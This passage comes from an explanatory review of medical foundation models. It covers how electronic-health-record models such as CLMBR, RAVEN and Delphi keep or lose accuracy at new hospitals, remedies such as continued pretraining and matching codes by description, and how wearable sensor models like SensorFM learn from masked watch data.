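- **A new hospital without local labels.** The model makes zero-shot predictions for patients it knows nothing about except their records.

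A new classifier trained on the new hospital's labels can correct some of the model's errors. If the new hospital orders twice as many blood tests as the original one, the model's outputs may shift in much the same way for every patient, and the classifier can adjust for that. But if the model can't process the one code that distinguishes two patients, its outputs for both are the same, and a classifier that uses only those outputs can't tell them apart.

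### Later years at the same hospital

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) was an early test of how CLMBR, Stanford's next-event model, handles change over time. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues pretrained versions of the model on records from 2009 to 2012, trained logistic regressions on the outputs, and applied them to patients admitted as late as 2021. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the codes that appeared in several time windows before the prediction. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care.

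The count-based model became less accurate at predicting long stays and intensive care, especially from 2017 on, but its predictions of death and readmission stayed about as accurate as before. On the first two tasks, its AUROC fell by an average of 7% after five to nine years, compared with 3% for the transformer version of CLMBR. The transformer lost less accuracy over time when the team pretrained it on more patients, up to 1.8 million, which suggests that more data can make a model more robust as well as more accurate.

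The results were less clear with a much smaller pretraining set of 29,026 patients. CLMBR still ranked patients in later years better than counts did on most tasks, but its calibration for death and readmission worsened more. The researchers also trained the same networks without pretraining, on labelled patients alone. In 2017–2021 these networks tended to do better than CLMBR on long stays and worse on intensive care, so some of CLMBR's durability probably came from the type of network rather than pretraining.

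A hospital changes over nine years. For example, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. But much stays the same, including the records system and many local habits, so a model that remains accurate over the years at Stanford may still fail in New York.

### A Stanford model at Columbia

As part of their Columbia benchmark, Jeanselme and colleagues took a model pretrained at Stanford, kept its weights fixed and trained classifiers on Columbia's labelled patients. The Stanford model did worse than both the model pretrained at Columbia and the supervised baseline.

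Columbia is a hard test for an imported model, though, because it has millions of patients of its own for pretraining and very detailed tables for its baselines. The hospitals that most need a shared model have neither. Results elsewhere have been better. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) found that an adapted Stanford model matched boosted trees trained locally.

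### A Stanford model in Italy

In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied CLMBR to records from the Maugeri hospital in Pavia to predict how long patients would stay. They used what the hospital had recorded by midnight on the day of admission and during any earlier admissions. They excluded palliative care, day-hospital visits and stays of less than 24 hours, leaving 81,371 admissions between 2012 and 2025.

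The researchers ran each record through the fixed model, then trained gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network locally on the 768 numbers it produced. They also trained both kinds of local model on counts of codes. Their main score was R², the share of the variation in length of stay that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. They calculated R² on the logarithm of length of stay so that a few very long stays would not dominate.

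The best model with CLMBR's outputs had an R² of 0.705 and a median error of 3.0 days, compared with 0.685 and 3.2 days for the best count-based model. A model that used only age, sex, department and the number of admissions in the previous six months had an R² of 0.5. CLMBR therefore worked in Italy, but it added little to what the hospital could have achieved by counting codes. Without a Stanford result for the same task, we can't tell how much accuracy it lost in the move to Italy.

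The overall scores also overstate how well every model performs. Rehabilitation patients at Maugeri stay for 30 days on average and surgical patients for less than four, so a model can explain much of the variation by identifying the department alone. When Nicora and colleagues trained separate models for each type of department, all the scores fell. CLMBR's outputs did best in surgery (R² of 0.569) and general medicine (0.599). Counts did slightly better in oncology (0.17 compared with 0.16) and in rehabilitation (0.36 compared with 0.33), which accounts for 40% of the hospital's admissions.

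The results also depend on how often a patient has been admitted:

| R² in the test set | Patients with one admission | Patients with several admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, boosted trees | 0.693 | **0.679** |
| Counts, neural network | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| CLMBR, boosted trees | 0.765 | 0.546 |
| CLMBR, neural network | **0.797** | 0.618 |

All of CLMBR's advantage came from patients with a single admission. For patients with several, who made up more than half of the test admissions, boosted trees on counts scored 0.061 higher. This is odd, because record models are supposed to be good at making sense of long histories. Nicora and colleagues suggest that patients who keep returning may be more varied, or that their old records may say little about the current stay, but they call both explanations speculative. Neither explains why boosted trees on counts did so much better for these patients.

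The comparison may also have slightly disadvantaged the count-based model, because it included codes from earlier admissions only if they had an equivalent in CLMBR's vocabulary. A hospital building its own count-based model would have no reason to exclude the other codes.

CLMBR had a clearer lead when the researchers trained on the 51,675 earlier admissions and tested on 29,696 from the Covid period. R² was 0.65 with CLMBR's outputs and 0.608 with counts, a gap of 0.042, which is twice the gap in the main test. As in the Stanford study, the pretrained model seems to have held up better over time, although both models also had fewer admissions to learn from than in the main test.

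When Nicora and colleagues clustered CLMBR's outputs for Italian records without length-of-stay data, they found three groups of patients with median stays of 7, 12 and 21 days. They present this as further evidence that the model extracted useful information from the records. The evidence is weaker if the groups mostly correspond to departments, which they may, since the median stay is 22 days in rehabilitation and 6 or 7 in oncology and general medicine.

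The researchers consider the errors too large for clinical use. In rehabilitation, where planning beds weeks ahead would be most useful, even the best models had a median error of more than six days.

### RAVEN at Stanford, without local labels

The Italian hospital had tens of thousands of past admissions with a known length of stay, but a hospital may have hardly any labelled cases of a rare disease. Gao and colleagues pretrained RAVEN at NYU and tested it on Stanford's EHRSHOT data without giving it any Stanford labels. For each of six diagnoses, the model predicted whether a patient would receive that diagnosis for the first time within a year of leaving hospital.

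They compared RAVEN with four models trained on Stanford's labels: boosted trees, logistic regression, a random forest (another method based on decision trees) and a classifier on top of CLMBR. The last of these had the further benefit of pretraining at Stanford. With all the labels, the best of the four beat RAVEN on every diagnosis. For four of the diagnoses, Gao and colleagues give both scores:

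| AUROC at Stanford | RAVEN, no local labels | Best model with all local labels |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

The gap is negligible for high blood pressure and large for pancreatic cancer. RAVEN looks much better when the local models have few labels to train on. For lupus and high blood pressure, it beat all four local models even when each was trained on 128 patients with the disease and 128 without it. Finding 128 lupus cases would require labelling roughly 3,200 visits. For pancreatic cancer, RAVEN was ahead until the local models had more than 32 patients in each group.

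These scores somewhat overstate RAVEN's performance. Gao and colleagues tested three versions, which differ in how strongly training penalises repeated diagnoses, and the table shows the best version for each disease. For coeliac disease, the other two scored only 0.572 and 0.604. A hospital without labels would not know which version to choose. The penalty did not consistently help here, since the version without it did best on four of the six diagnoses.

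The scores for rare diseases are also very uncertain because the tests included only 20 positive examples for lupus and 21 for coeliac disease. The 95% confidence interval for RAVEN's lupus score runs from 0.66 to 0.87, so its deficit of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

Comparing these results with those from NYU doesn't show how much accuracy RAVEN lost, because the tests were different. At NYU, the researchers excluded any disease that appeared within a year, while at Stanford they counted only those cases. The main version's AUROC for heart attack was 0.793 at NYU and 0.686 at Stanford, but for pancreatic cancer it rose from 0.693 to 0.784. RAVEN is unlikely to have become better at finding pancreatic cancer at a hospital whose codes it can only partly process. The rise probably reflects the different test, since a cancer that doctors will diagnose in the next few months has often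 left traces in the record already.

A hospital would need labels to check whether RAVEN works there and, even if it ranks patients well, to turn its scores into usable risk estimates.

### Delphi in Denmark

The developers of Delphi-2M, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), trained it on about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank research project, then applied it with the same weights to 1.9 million people in Denmark. It ranked the Danes by disease risk only slightly less accurately than it ranked the British participants.

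This is probably the most encouraging result for transfer without local labels, but transfer is easier for Delphi than for most record models. Delphi records each diagnosis only once, so it doesn't matter whether a Danish doctor enters "diabetes" at every visit or only at the first. It also doesn't use drugs or laboratory tests, so nobody has to match thousands of local codes for them. But hospitals often need that information to predict what will happen in the next few days.

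UK Biobank's participants are volunteers and tend to be healthier than the general population. A model trained on them could rank Danish patients correctly by risk and still underestimate how many will fall ill. The small drop in ranking accuracy also doesn't show whether Delphi predicts better than a simple model trained on the Danish records. Researchers would have to compare the two directly.

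### Why do models lose accuracy between hospitals?

The most basic problem is that the model's vocabulary may not include the new hospital's codes. CLMBR's vocabulary holds 26,249 tokens, chosen because they were common at Stanford, while the Italian database has hundreds of thousands of concepts. When an Italian code was missing from the vocabulary, Nicora and colleagues looked for an equivalent or more general one, so a rare type of pneumonia might become plain "pneumonia". They went up at most three levels in the code hierarchy because codes above that would be too vague to be useful.

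| Type of code | Share with a match in CLMBR's vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 98% |
| Procedures | 75% |
| Laboratory tests and other measurements | 69% |
| Drugs | 36% |

Diagnosis codes matched well because the classifications are international and have a clear hierarchy. Drug codes vary more between countries, and almost two-thirds of them had no match. If our invented patient moved to Pavia and her metformin was among them, CLMBR's input would show diabetes but no treatment, and the model couldn't distinguish a drug she doesn't take from one whose code it can't read.

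These percentages count each code once, however often doctors use it, so the loss of information could be smaller or larger. At Maugeri, 55 codes account for half of all diagnoses, and a hospital could check those by hand. Matched codes can also lose detail, since the 98% includes diagnoses that the researchers replaced with more general ones. After mapping and filtering, the Italian records used 4,017 different tokens, about 15% of CLMBR's vocabulary.

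RAVEN lost even more. Stanford uses different codes from NYU for many concepts, and its data include items, such as vital signs, that were absent from RAVEN's training data. Gao and colleagues could therefore use only 25% of the rows in the Stanford data. The local models could also use the rest, so RAVEN's deficit reflects missing data as well as missing labels and a change of hospital, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

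Two hospitals that share all their codes may still use them at very different rates. Columbia records 118.4 distinct events per patient a year, while Stanford records 28.6. A patient with 100 events in a year would look very ill in Stanford's data but ordinary in Columbia's. A model pretrained at Stanford may well have learned to treat a large number of events as a sign of serious illness.

When records are denser, the model also covers fewer years of a patient's history. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, CLMBR can take in only 496 codes at once. That would cover about 17 years at Stanford's rate and about four at Columbia's. The real periods are shorter because codes repeat, but the ratio shows roughly how much less history the model would cover at Columbia. An old heart attack that would fit in the model's input at Stanford might be left out at Columbia. Continued pretraining on local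 records could help a model adapt to denser records, but it would not increase the number of codes the model can take in.

Hospitals also organise care differently. Maugeri specialises in rehabilitation, where patients stay for several weeks, and a Californian hospital may have few such patients. Nicora and colleagues think this mismatch may partly explain why counts did better in rehabilitation and oncology. In oncology, though, no model did well. Ten codes made up 99.2% of the entries in one of the main tables for those patients, and the data lacked the cancer's stage, which doctors usually write in their notes. Better transfer can't supply the stage, because the codes don't include it at any hospital.

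Models built without pretraining have these problems too. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues cite a sepsis model that Epic developed on data from 2013 to 2015 and that many American hospitals had adopted. When researchers tested it on patients at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019, it performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms. Both the hospital and the years had changed, so it isn't clear which affected performance more. Count-based models are more practical to replace, because a hospital with enough labels can train a new one on its own codes in a few hours or days, while most hospitals can't pretrain a new record model.

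## Can local training or shared codes make a record model work at a new hospital?

Local training and shared codes can both help. The best results come from continued pretraining, which means training the model further on the new hospital's own unlabelled records. After this step, a Stanford model outperformed locally trained boosted trees at two other hospitals. Matching the new hospital's codes to ones the model can use also helps, mostly for predicting disease when labels are scarce. Training on many hospitals from the start works well in intensive care, but it also works for plain logistic regression, so it is unclear how much pretraining adds.

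The new hospital has to supply different things for each remedy:

| Remedy | Patient records | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | On the order of 100,000 patients, in the model's data format | In the best case, 64 patients with the outcome and 64 without | A few data-centre graphics chips |
| Matching codes by meaning | A description of every local code | None or a few dozen to rank patients, more to calibrate risks | Little for matching, more if the model needs fine-tuning |
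| Training on many hospitals | The same measurements as the other hospitals | A few hundred patients to recalibrate or fine-tune | Almost none for logistic regression, more for a neural network |

### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* was the first test of continued pretraining across hospitals for a model of coded records. The researchers adapted CLMBR, Stanford's next-event model, separately to SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the adult patients in MIMIC. The eight outcomes they predicted were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and five dangerous laboratory results, such as very low sodium.

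The researchers converted both hospitals' records to OMOP, the format that CLMBR requires. They continued training CLMBR on local patients, using its original task of predicting the next code, then froze its weights and trained a linear probe for each outcome. For comparison, they trained boosted trees on counts of codes in local records and pretrained a network of the same design from scratch on those records.

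| Average AUROC over eight outcomes | SickKids, 128 labels | SickKids, all labels | MIMIC, 128 labels | MIMIC, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.752 | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining | 0.850 | 0.901 | 0.798 | 0.848 |
| Local model from scratch | | 0.900 | | 0.850 |

With all the labels, the unchanged model's lead over the trees was not statistically significant, but its lead after continued pretraining was. With only 128 labels, the adapted model came within 0.01 of trees trained on all the labels, roughly 27,000 at SickKids and 31,000 in MIMIC. The study's best-known claim, that the adapted model needs less than 1% of the labels, is based on this result.

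In practice, a hospital would need more than 128 labelled patients. Each sample contained 64 patients with the outcome, where that many existed, and 64 without. Only 92 of the 37,960 SickKids patients had very low sodium, and about 64 of those would have been in the training set, so the "1%" sample included nearly every available case. The researchers also chose the probes' settings on a full validation set, which at SickKids held more than 5,000 labelled patients. A hospital can compute all eight outcomes from its database with almost no effort. Needing fewer labels matters more when a doctor has to read charts to confirm a diagnosis, but none of the study's outcomes required that.

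The averages also hide large differences between outcomes. Nearly half of the adapted model's lead at SickKids came from predicting low sodium, where it scored 0.957 and the trees scored 0.783, but the test set had only about 14 cases. The trees were better at predicting long stays, by 0.866 to 0.839 at SickKids and 0.831 to 0.823 in MIMIC. They might also have done better on other outcomes with more detailed inputs, as the baselines did in the Columbia benchmark.

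### How much local data does it take?

Continued pretraining on 10% of the SickKids training patients, or 40% of those in MIMIC, gave results that the researchers could not distinguish from those of a local model pretrained on all of them. The study's figure of 60 to 90% less data comes from these shares. Each share is roughly 100,000 patients, more than many small hospitals could supply. Continued pretraining was also 58 to 70% faster than pretraining from scratch, and the team never used more than four V100 graphics chips, which were already old by then.

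A hospital with fewer patients would do better to use the Stanford model unchanged than to pretrain its own. At SickKids, a model pretrained from scratch on 1% of the training patients, more than 10,000 people, did worse than the unchanged Stanford model. The local model did better than the Stanford model when it was pretrained on 80% of the patients.

The starting model also matters. After adaptation to MIMIC, the SickKids model had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.848 for the Stanford model. The researchers attribute the difference to Stanford's larger and more varied population, which includes patients from a children's hospital.

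The Columbia result, in which a Stanford model performed worse than a local baseline, doesn't contradict any of this, because Jeanselme and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed. It is not known whether continued pretraining would have closed the gap.

Later work on EHR-FM, the model trained on Taiwanese and American records, does support the idea that local records are especially valuable. Sun and colleagues pretrained versions with 160 million parameters on different mixtures of data, then fine-tuned each on American patients to predict 11 diseases:

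| Pretraining data | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.290 |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.898 | 0.316 |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 | 0.325 |
| The same American tokens, repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.912 | 0.334 |

Training repeatedly on a small set of American records worked better than training on 60 times as many distinct records from Taiwan. Adding Taiwanese records to the American ones helped only a little. A hospital with some data of its own should therefore expect most of the benefit to come from those data, even if it starts with a model from elsewhere.

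Continued pretraining did not add the missing codes to CLMBR's vocabulary, so the adapted model still processed fewer events than the local model, 51% fewer at SickKids and 31% fewer in MIMIC. But it matched the local model on average, which suggests that many of the missing events were redundant for these outcomes.

### Representing a code by its description

A record model normally stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each medical code. It learns these numbers from records that contain the code, so it has no useful embedding for a code that never appeared in training. But codes come with descriptions, and a language model can turn descriptions such as "metformin 500 mg tablet" and "metformin hydrochloride, oral" into similar embeddings, even if the codes come from different countries. A prediction model that has learned what the first code implies about a patient's health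 can then treat the second in much the same way.

*Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries* (Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes GRASP, which uses this method. The researchers used an OpenAI language model to compute an embedding for every OMOP concept and stored the embeddings in a table. A hospital only has to look up its codes in the table, so no patient data leave the site. The researchers then trained a transformer on 391,921 UK Biobank participants to predict 21 diseases and death. Only the embeddings came from pretraining, and the transformer learned from labelled outcomes, so GRASP isn't a record model in the sense used here.

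The evaluation used the C-index, a relative of AUROC that measures how often the person who falls ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. Within UK Biobank, the descriptions made little difference. GRASP improved on a model that used only age and sex by 0.081, compared with gains of 0.078 for XGBoost and 0.069 for the same transformer with random embeddings.

The benefit appeared when the researchers applied the models, without further training, to 253,991 people in the Finnish project FinnGen and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. In Finland, GRASP's average improvement over predictions from age and sex was 88% larger than that of models without language embeddings. At Mount Sinai, it was 47% larger. The advantage was statistically clear for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland but only five at Mount Sinai.

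Kirchler and colleagues also tried skipping the conversion to OMOP, which takes hospitals a lot of work. GRASP's improvement at Mount Sinai was 0.056 with diagnoses converted to OMOP and 0.036, about two-thirds as large, with the hospital's original ICD-10 codes. XGBoost could not make predictions from the unconverted codes because its inputs were tied to the codes it was trained on.

GRASP ignores the detailed order of events, and a hospital would still have to recalibrate its risk estimates. Models can also transfer to new sites without language embeddings when the diseases are common and the records are reasonably similar. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* reports that risk scores trained on Estonian and British records remained predictive in other countries' biobanks, although the scores for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer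 performed poorly everywhere.

It is not clear what a medical code's description should include. Zitnik Lab's *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* combines the description's text with the code's links to related codes. Using it in five record models raised AUPRC by 4% to 11%, depending on the dataset. But when Kirchler and colleagues added similar links to GRASP's descriptions, the results barely changed.

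Writing out the whole record as text also makes a model less dependent on particular codes. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this approach at Stanford and on UK Biobank. In *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, it matched or slightly beat a specialised record model on some outcomes but took far more computation. Pretraining a new model on written-out codes can make predictions worse. When Sun and colleagues tried it for breast cancer, the model's AUPRC was 0.114, compared with 0.177 for a model pretrained on the codes themselves. The text model had memorised the code names, so it had nothing left to predict after the first word or so of each name.

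### Translating codes between Taiwan and the United States

Developers can instead replace each foreign code with the closest one that the model already has. Sun and colleagues did this to combine their Taiwanese and American records. Paracetamol, for example, has one code in the American data but hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. The researchers used official conversion tables first, then matches suggested by a language model, and finally approximate text matching. They left any remaining codes unchanged.

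EHR-FM's pretraining data came from both the Taiwanese and American health systems, so its good results on their patients don't show that it works at a new hospital. The external evaluation used Stanford's EHRSHOT dataset, where more than 20% of codes had no match before translation. Sun and colleagues predicted six new diagnoses from 1 to 128 positive examples and an equal number of negative ones. The smallest EHR-FM model is almost the same size as CLMBR and beat it at nearly every number of examples, even though CLMBR had trained on Stanford patients. The largest EHR-FM model did even better.

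That is an impressive result for an outside model, but CLMBR is weak at predicting new diagnoses, and the test left out hospital stays, which CLMBR predicts best.

*Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) included both kinds of outcome. It used data from 3.98 million patients in the same Taiwanese insurance database as EHR-FM and tested transfer to MIMIC and Stanford. When a Stanford code had no direct equivalent, a language model searched for the Taiwanese code with the most similar description and rejected matches below a set threshold.

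Unlike EHR-FM, Zhang's method trains a separate network for each outcome, using Taiwanese labels. For heart attack, training produces similar representations for patients who later had one and separates them from everyone else. It doesn't make the other patients' representations similar to each other, since people who avoid a heart attack may have little else in common. A hospital that wants to predict eight outcomes needs eight networks, so the method gives up one of the main attractions of a foundation model.

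In MIMIC, pretraining on Taiwanese data provided most of the benefit of pretraining on local patients. AUROC for long stays was 0.785 without pretraining, 0.833 with Taiwanese pretraining and 0.855 with pretraining on MIMIC. For death within 90 days, the scores were 0.888, 0.914 and 0.924. AUROC for readmission improved by only about 0.01 with either kind of pretraining.

At Stanford, Zhang compared the Taiwanese networks with the best published result from CLMBR and three simpler models:

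| AUPRC at Stanford | 16 examples with and 16 without the outcome: best published, Taiwanese | All labels: best published, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.118, **0.153** | 0.184, **0.191** |
| High blood pressure | 0.224, **0.266** | 0.258, **0.295** |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 0.183, **0.234** | 0.258, **0.297** |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.123, **0.151** | **0.472**, 0.305 |
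| Lupus | 0.017, **0.036** | **0.179**, 0.093 |
| Hospital stay of at least 7 days | 0.337, **0.355** | **0.576**, 0.517 |
| Readmission within 30 days | **0.297**, 0.243 | **0.412**, 0.343 |
| Transfer to intensive care | **0.181**, 0.090 | **0.324**, 0.138 |

With few labels, the Taiwanese networks did better on all five diseases. Zhang suggests that the biology of a disease is similar in both countries, while the decision to move a patient to intensive care depends on local bed availability and habits. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments don't test it. With all the labels, the advantage disappeared for pancreatic cancer and lupus, which both have very few test cases.

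"Few labels" also understates how much labeled data the method used, because the networks had already learned from the outcomes of millions of Taiwanese patients. Those labels alone don't explain the gains, though. In a smaller experiment with 400,000 Taiwanese patients, ordinary supervised training on the labels raised AUPRC for high cholesterol at Stanford from 0.172 to 0.185. Training to fill in hidden codes, which needs no labels, raised it to 0.194, and Zhang's method raised it to 0.228.

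### Does pretraining add anything to data from many hospitals?

Intensive care is a good setting for studying this question because units in different hospitals measure many of the same things, such as heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, so matching codes is less of a problem. Researchers also have several public datasets.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, showed that a simple model can transfer well to new hospitals. They split 46 American hospitals from the eICU dataset in half, trained one logistic regression on the first half and tested it on the second. The model predicted death in hospital from 82 features, mainly vital signs and laboratory results from around the first day in intensive care.

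At the largest test hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.849 without being trained on any of its patients. A logistic regression trained only on that hospital's patients had an AUROC of 0.614 with the first 200 and 0.796 with 2,400. The researchers saw the same pattern at two other hospitals. For most hospitals, then, data from elsewhere would have been more useful than a few years of their own.

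However, AUROCs varied widely between hospitals, from 0.688 to 0.933. Calibration varied too. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, 56 patients died at one hospital and 143 at another. Johnson and colleagues corrected the predicted risks by fitting two numbers to local patients with known outcomes, which takes very little computation.

A pretrained model therefore has to beat a pooled supervised model, as well as one trained at a single hospital. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, came close to testing this. They pretrained an open model to forecast patients' measurements in two public datasets, then fine-tuned it on a third to predict death. They compared it with the same network trained from scratch on the third dataset:

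| Fine-tuned and tested on | Pretrained on | AUPRC with 1,000 labels: pretrained, from scratch | AUPRC with 9,000 labels: pretrained, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV and eICU | 0.362, 0.276 | 0.436, 0.371 |
| MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III and eICU | 0.290, 0.261 | 0.388, 0.384 |
| eICU | MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | 0.284, 0.209 | 0.352, 0.316 |

Pretraining helped in every row, especially with few labels. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so in the first two rows the pretraining data included records from the test hospital. In the third, the test hospitals were new, but all the pretraining data came from Boston. None of the rows covers a model pretrained at many hospitals and then tested at a new one. Jagd and colleagues also compared their model with networks trained only on the new dataset's labels, so we can't tell from their results whether a supervised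 model trained on the pooled hospitals would have done as well.

ICareFM, which combines data from eleven sources, is closer to the kind of model needed to answer this question. Jagd and colleagues describe it as the first model to combine pooled intensive care data with self-supervised pretraining. When they wrote, ICareFM's developers had not released the model or its code, so other teams could not run the comparison.

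Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) pretrained PULSE-ICU on 57,726 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, without pooling data from other hospitals, and fine-tuned it on the same dataset for 18 tasks. Applied unchanged to other datasets, it had an average AUROC of only about 0.65. The simple model trained on data from many hospitals did much better at new sites, although the two tests covered different outcomes. PULSE-ICU also lacked most of its inputs in the eICU data, which supplied 47 kinds of event instead of the 951 it was built for.

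Training on a small share of the local labels fixed much of this. With 1% of the labels from HiRID, a Swiss dataset of 31,517 stays, AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of the stay the model received. With 30% of the local labels, PULSE-ICU outperformed the same network trained from scratch on all of them in every dataset except eICU.

The exception, eICU, is the one dataset that already pools many hospitals. Jang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.864 for predicting death in intensive care when training on all of its labels, compared with 0.857 for LightGBM, and nearly the same AUPRC for both. On HiRID, the AUROC gap was much larger (0.927 versus 0.844). The LightGBM scores come from an earlier benchmark that may have selected patients and inputs differently, so neither gap is exact. Still, the results suggest that pretraining adds little once a supervised model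 has enough labelled patients from enough hospitals.

Death is the easiest outcome to pool, because every hospital records it and defines it the same way. For a rare complication that only a few hospitals have labelled, a large pooled training set may not exist, so pretraining could help more. Pooling also requires hospitals to share patient data, which many refuse to do for privacy reasons. With continued pretraining, the original hospital shares only the model's weights, and the new hospital can keep its records in-house.

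## How do wearable models learn, and does more sensor data help?

Most wearable models learn either by filling in hidden parts of a recording or by picking out recordings that come from the same person. More sensor data helps, as long as the model grows too. The best evidence comes from SensorFM, a Google model. Its average AUROC over 20 yes-or-no questions about health and lifestyle rose from 0.66 to 0.75 as the training data grew from 5,000 people to five million and the model became 800 times as large. SensorFM did much better than standard summaries of the same signals. For heart, lung and metabolic conditions, though, it was only slightly better than a model that used just age, sex, race and body mass index (BMI).

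### What a watch measures

A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and measures how much returns. That amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the skin, which produces a pulse wave. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). Software works out heart rate, the time between beats and blood oxygen from the wave. An accelerometer measures movement, which software uses to count steps and, together with the pulse, to estimate sleep stages. Some watches also measure skin temperature, sweat and the small drop in air pressure when the wearer climbs stairs.

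Developers decide how much of this detail a model receives. The Samsung model in *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (Thukral, Tanade and colleagues, 2026) uses the pulse wave itself. SensorFM, from *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses one-minute summaries. The Apple model in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly measures of behaviour.

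| Model | One input | Values in a complete input |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's pulse model | 10 seconds of pulse wave, mostly at 25 to 100 readings a second | 250 to 1,000 |
| SensorFM | One day of 34 measures, minute by minute | 48,960 |
| Apple's behaviour model | One week of 27 measures, hour by hour | 4,536 |

The pulse wave shows the shape of each beat, but watches don't record it continuously because the optical sensor uses a lot of power. One-minute summaries can cover the whole day but lose the individual beats. Google has little choice but to use summaries, since its watches discard the raw signals to save battery and storage. Apple's hourly measures include quantities that other algorithms have calculated, such as walking speed and VO2 max, a measure of fitness.

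### Filling in a masked day

The first objective, masked reconstruction, hides part of a recording and trains the model to fill it in. One day from our invented patient's watch, in the format of Google's LSM-2, covers 1,440 minutes and 26 features. SensorFM cuts each feature into 20-minute pieces and treats each piece as a token, which would turn this day into 72 × 26 = 1,872 tokens.

Suppose she charges the watch from midnight to 4 a.m., and the watch switches off three of the features for the rest of the day to save power. The training procedure then hides everything from noon to midnight:

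| Pieces | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing because the watch was charging | 312 |
| Missing because three features were off | 180 |
| Recorded, but hidden for training | 828 |
| Recorded and visible to the model | 552 |
| Total | 1,872 |

The model has to reconstruct the afternoon and evening from the 552 visible pieces. Training scores it only on the 828 pieces whose true values the researchers have. The 492 missing pieces aren't scored, so the model's guesses about her heart while the watch was charging don't affect training.

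SensorFM expresses each value as a number of standard deviations from that feature's average, so that errors can be compared across features. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute and the model predicts 78 when the true value is 84, the error is 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.16 when squared. Always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 0.285 for the largest SensorFM model.

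To achieve a low error, the model must learn how the signals relate. For example, heart rate rises after a flight of stairs and falls during sleep, and data from a person's morning helps predict her evening. SensorFM's training varies what it hides so that the model learns different relationships. Sometimes it hides 80% of the pieces at random, sometimes all the features for half of the day, and sometimes half of the features for the whole day.

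### A watch on the bedside table

Suppose our patient takes the watch off for two hours and leaves it running on a table. The accelerometer shows no movement and the temperature sensor reads 21°C. If the model treated these as readings from her body, it would infer that she was lying still with very cold skin.

The first safeguard is to identify when nobody is wearing the watch. SensorFM's developers discard data from periods when the device detects that it is off the wrist, because their filter for impossible values allows skin temperatures from 0 to 41°C and would accept a reading of 21°C. *Wearable accelerometer-derived physical activity and incident disease*, a study of UK Biobank participants, used a simpler rule that treated the sensor as off if it had barely moved in any direction for at least 60 minutes. That rule would catch the two hours on the table but miss a watch taken off for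 a 20-minute shower.

The second safeguard is to leave gaps unfilled. Developers used to draw a straight line between the values on either side of a gap, or discard incomplete days. Liu and McDuff (2026) point out in *SensorFM* that the first can introduce bias and the second wastes data. If our patient's heart rate was 70 before she took off the watch and 74 afterwards, a straight line would show two calm hours, even if she had spent them swimming. SensorFM instead uses a method from LSM-2 that gives real gaps the same marker as pieces hidden for training. When the researchers later summarise a person's recordings to predict a health outcome, they average the model's outputs only over pieces that contain data.

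Erturk and colleagues instead fill each gap in the data for Apple's behaviour model with the measure's average value, and add a second column for each measure that records whether the value is real. The model's 27 measures therefore become 54 columns. This simple method worked better than the more elaborate ones they tried, such as filling gaps with each person's own average or listing only the values that exist.

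Gaps in the data can be informative. If someone charges her watch at seven every evening, the model may learn that routine from the gaps, much as record models learn hospital routines from the timing of blood tests. That information could become misleading if she buys a watch with a longer battery life.

A model trained to fill in hidden data can also fill in real gaps. When Narayanswamy and colleagues hid an hour of data, SensorFM's error was 0.47, compared with 0.78 for filling the gap with a straight line. With three hours hidden, the errors were 0.57 and 0.96. SensorFM did even better when only a few features were missing, though many of its features come from the same pulse sensor and so help predict one another.

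Their example of a practical benefit is less convincing. They deleted one hour from each day and report that SensorFM recovered the daily step count with 99.7% accuracy. That figure compares average step counts across everyone: 6,227 in the full data, 5,959 with the hour missing and 6,208 after SensorFM filled it in. Multiplying the incomplete count by 24/23 would give 6,218, which is slightly closer to the full count. The average can also be accurate even if the model adds too many steps for some people and too few for others.

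### Matching recordings from the same person

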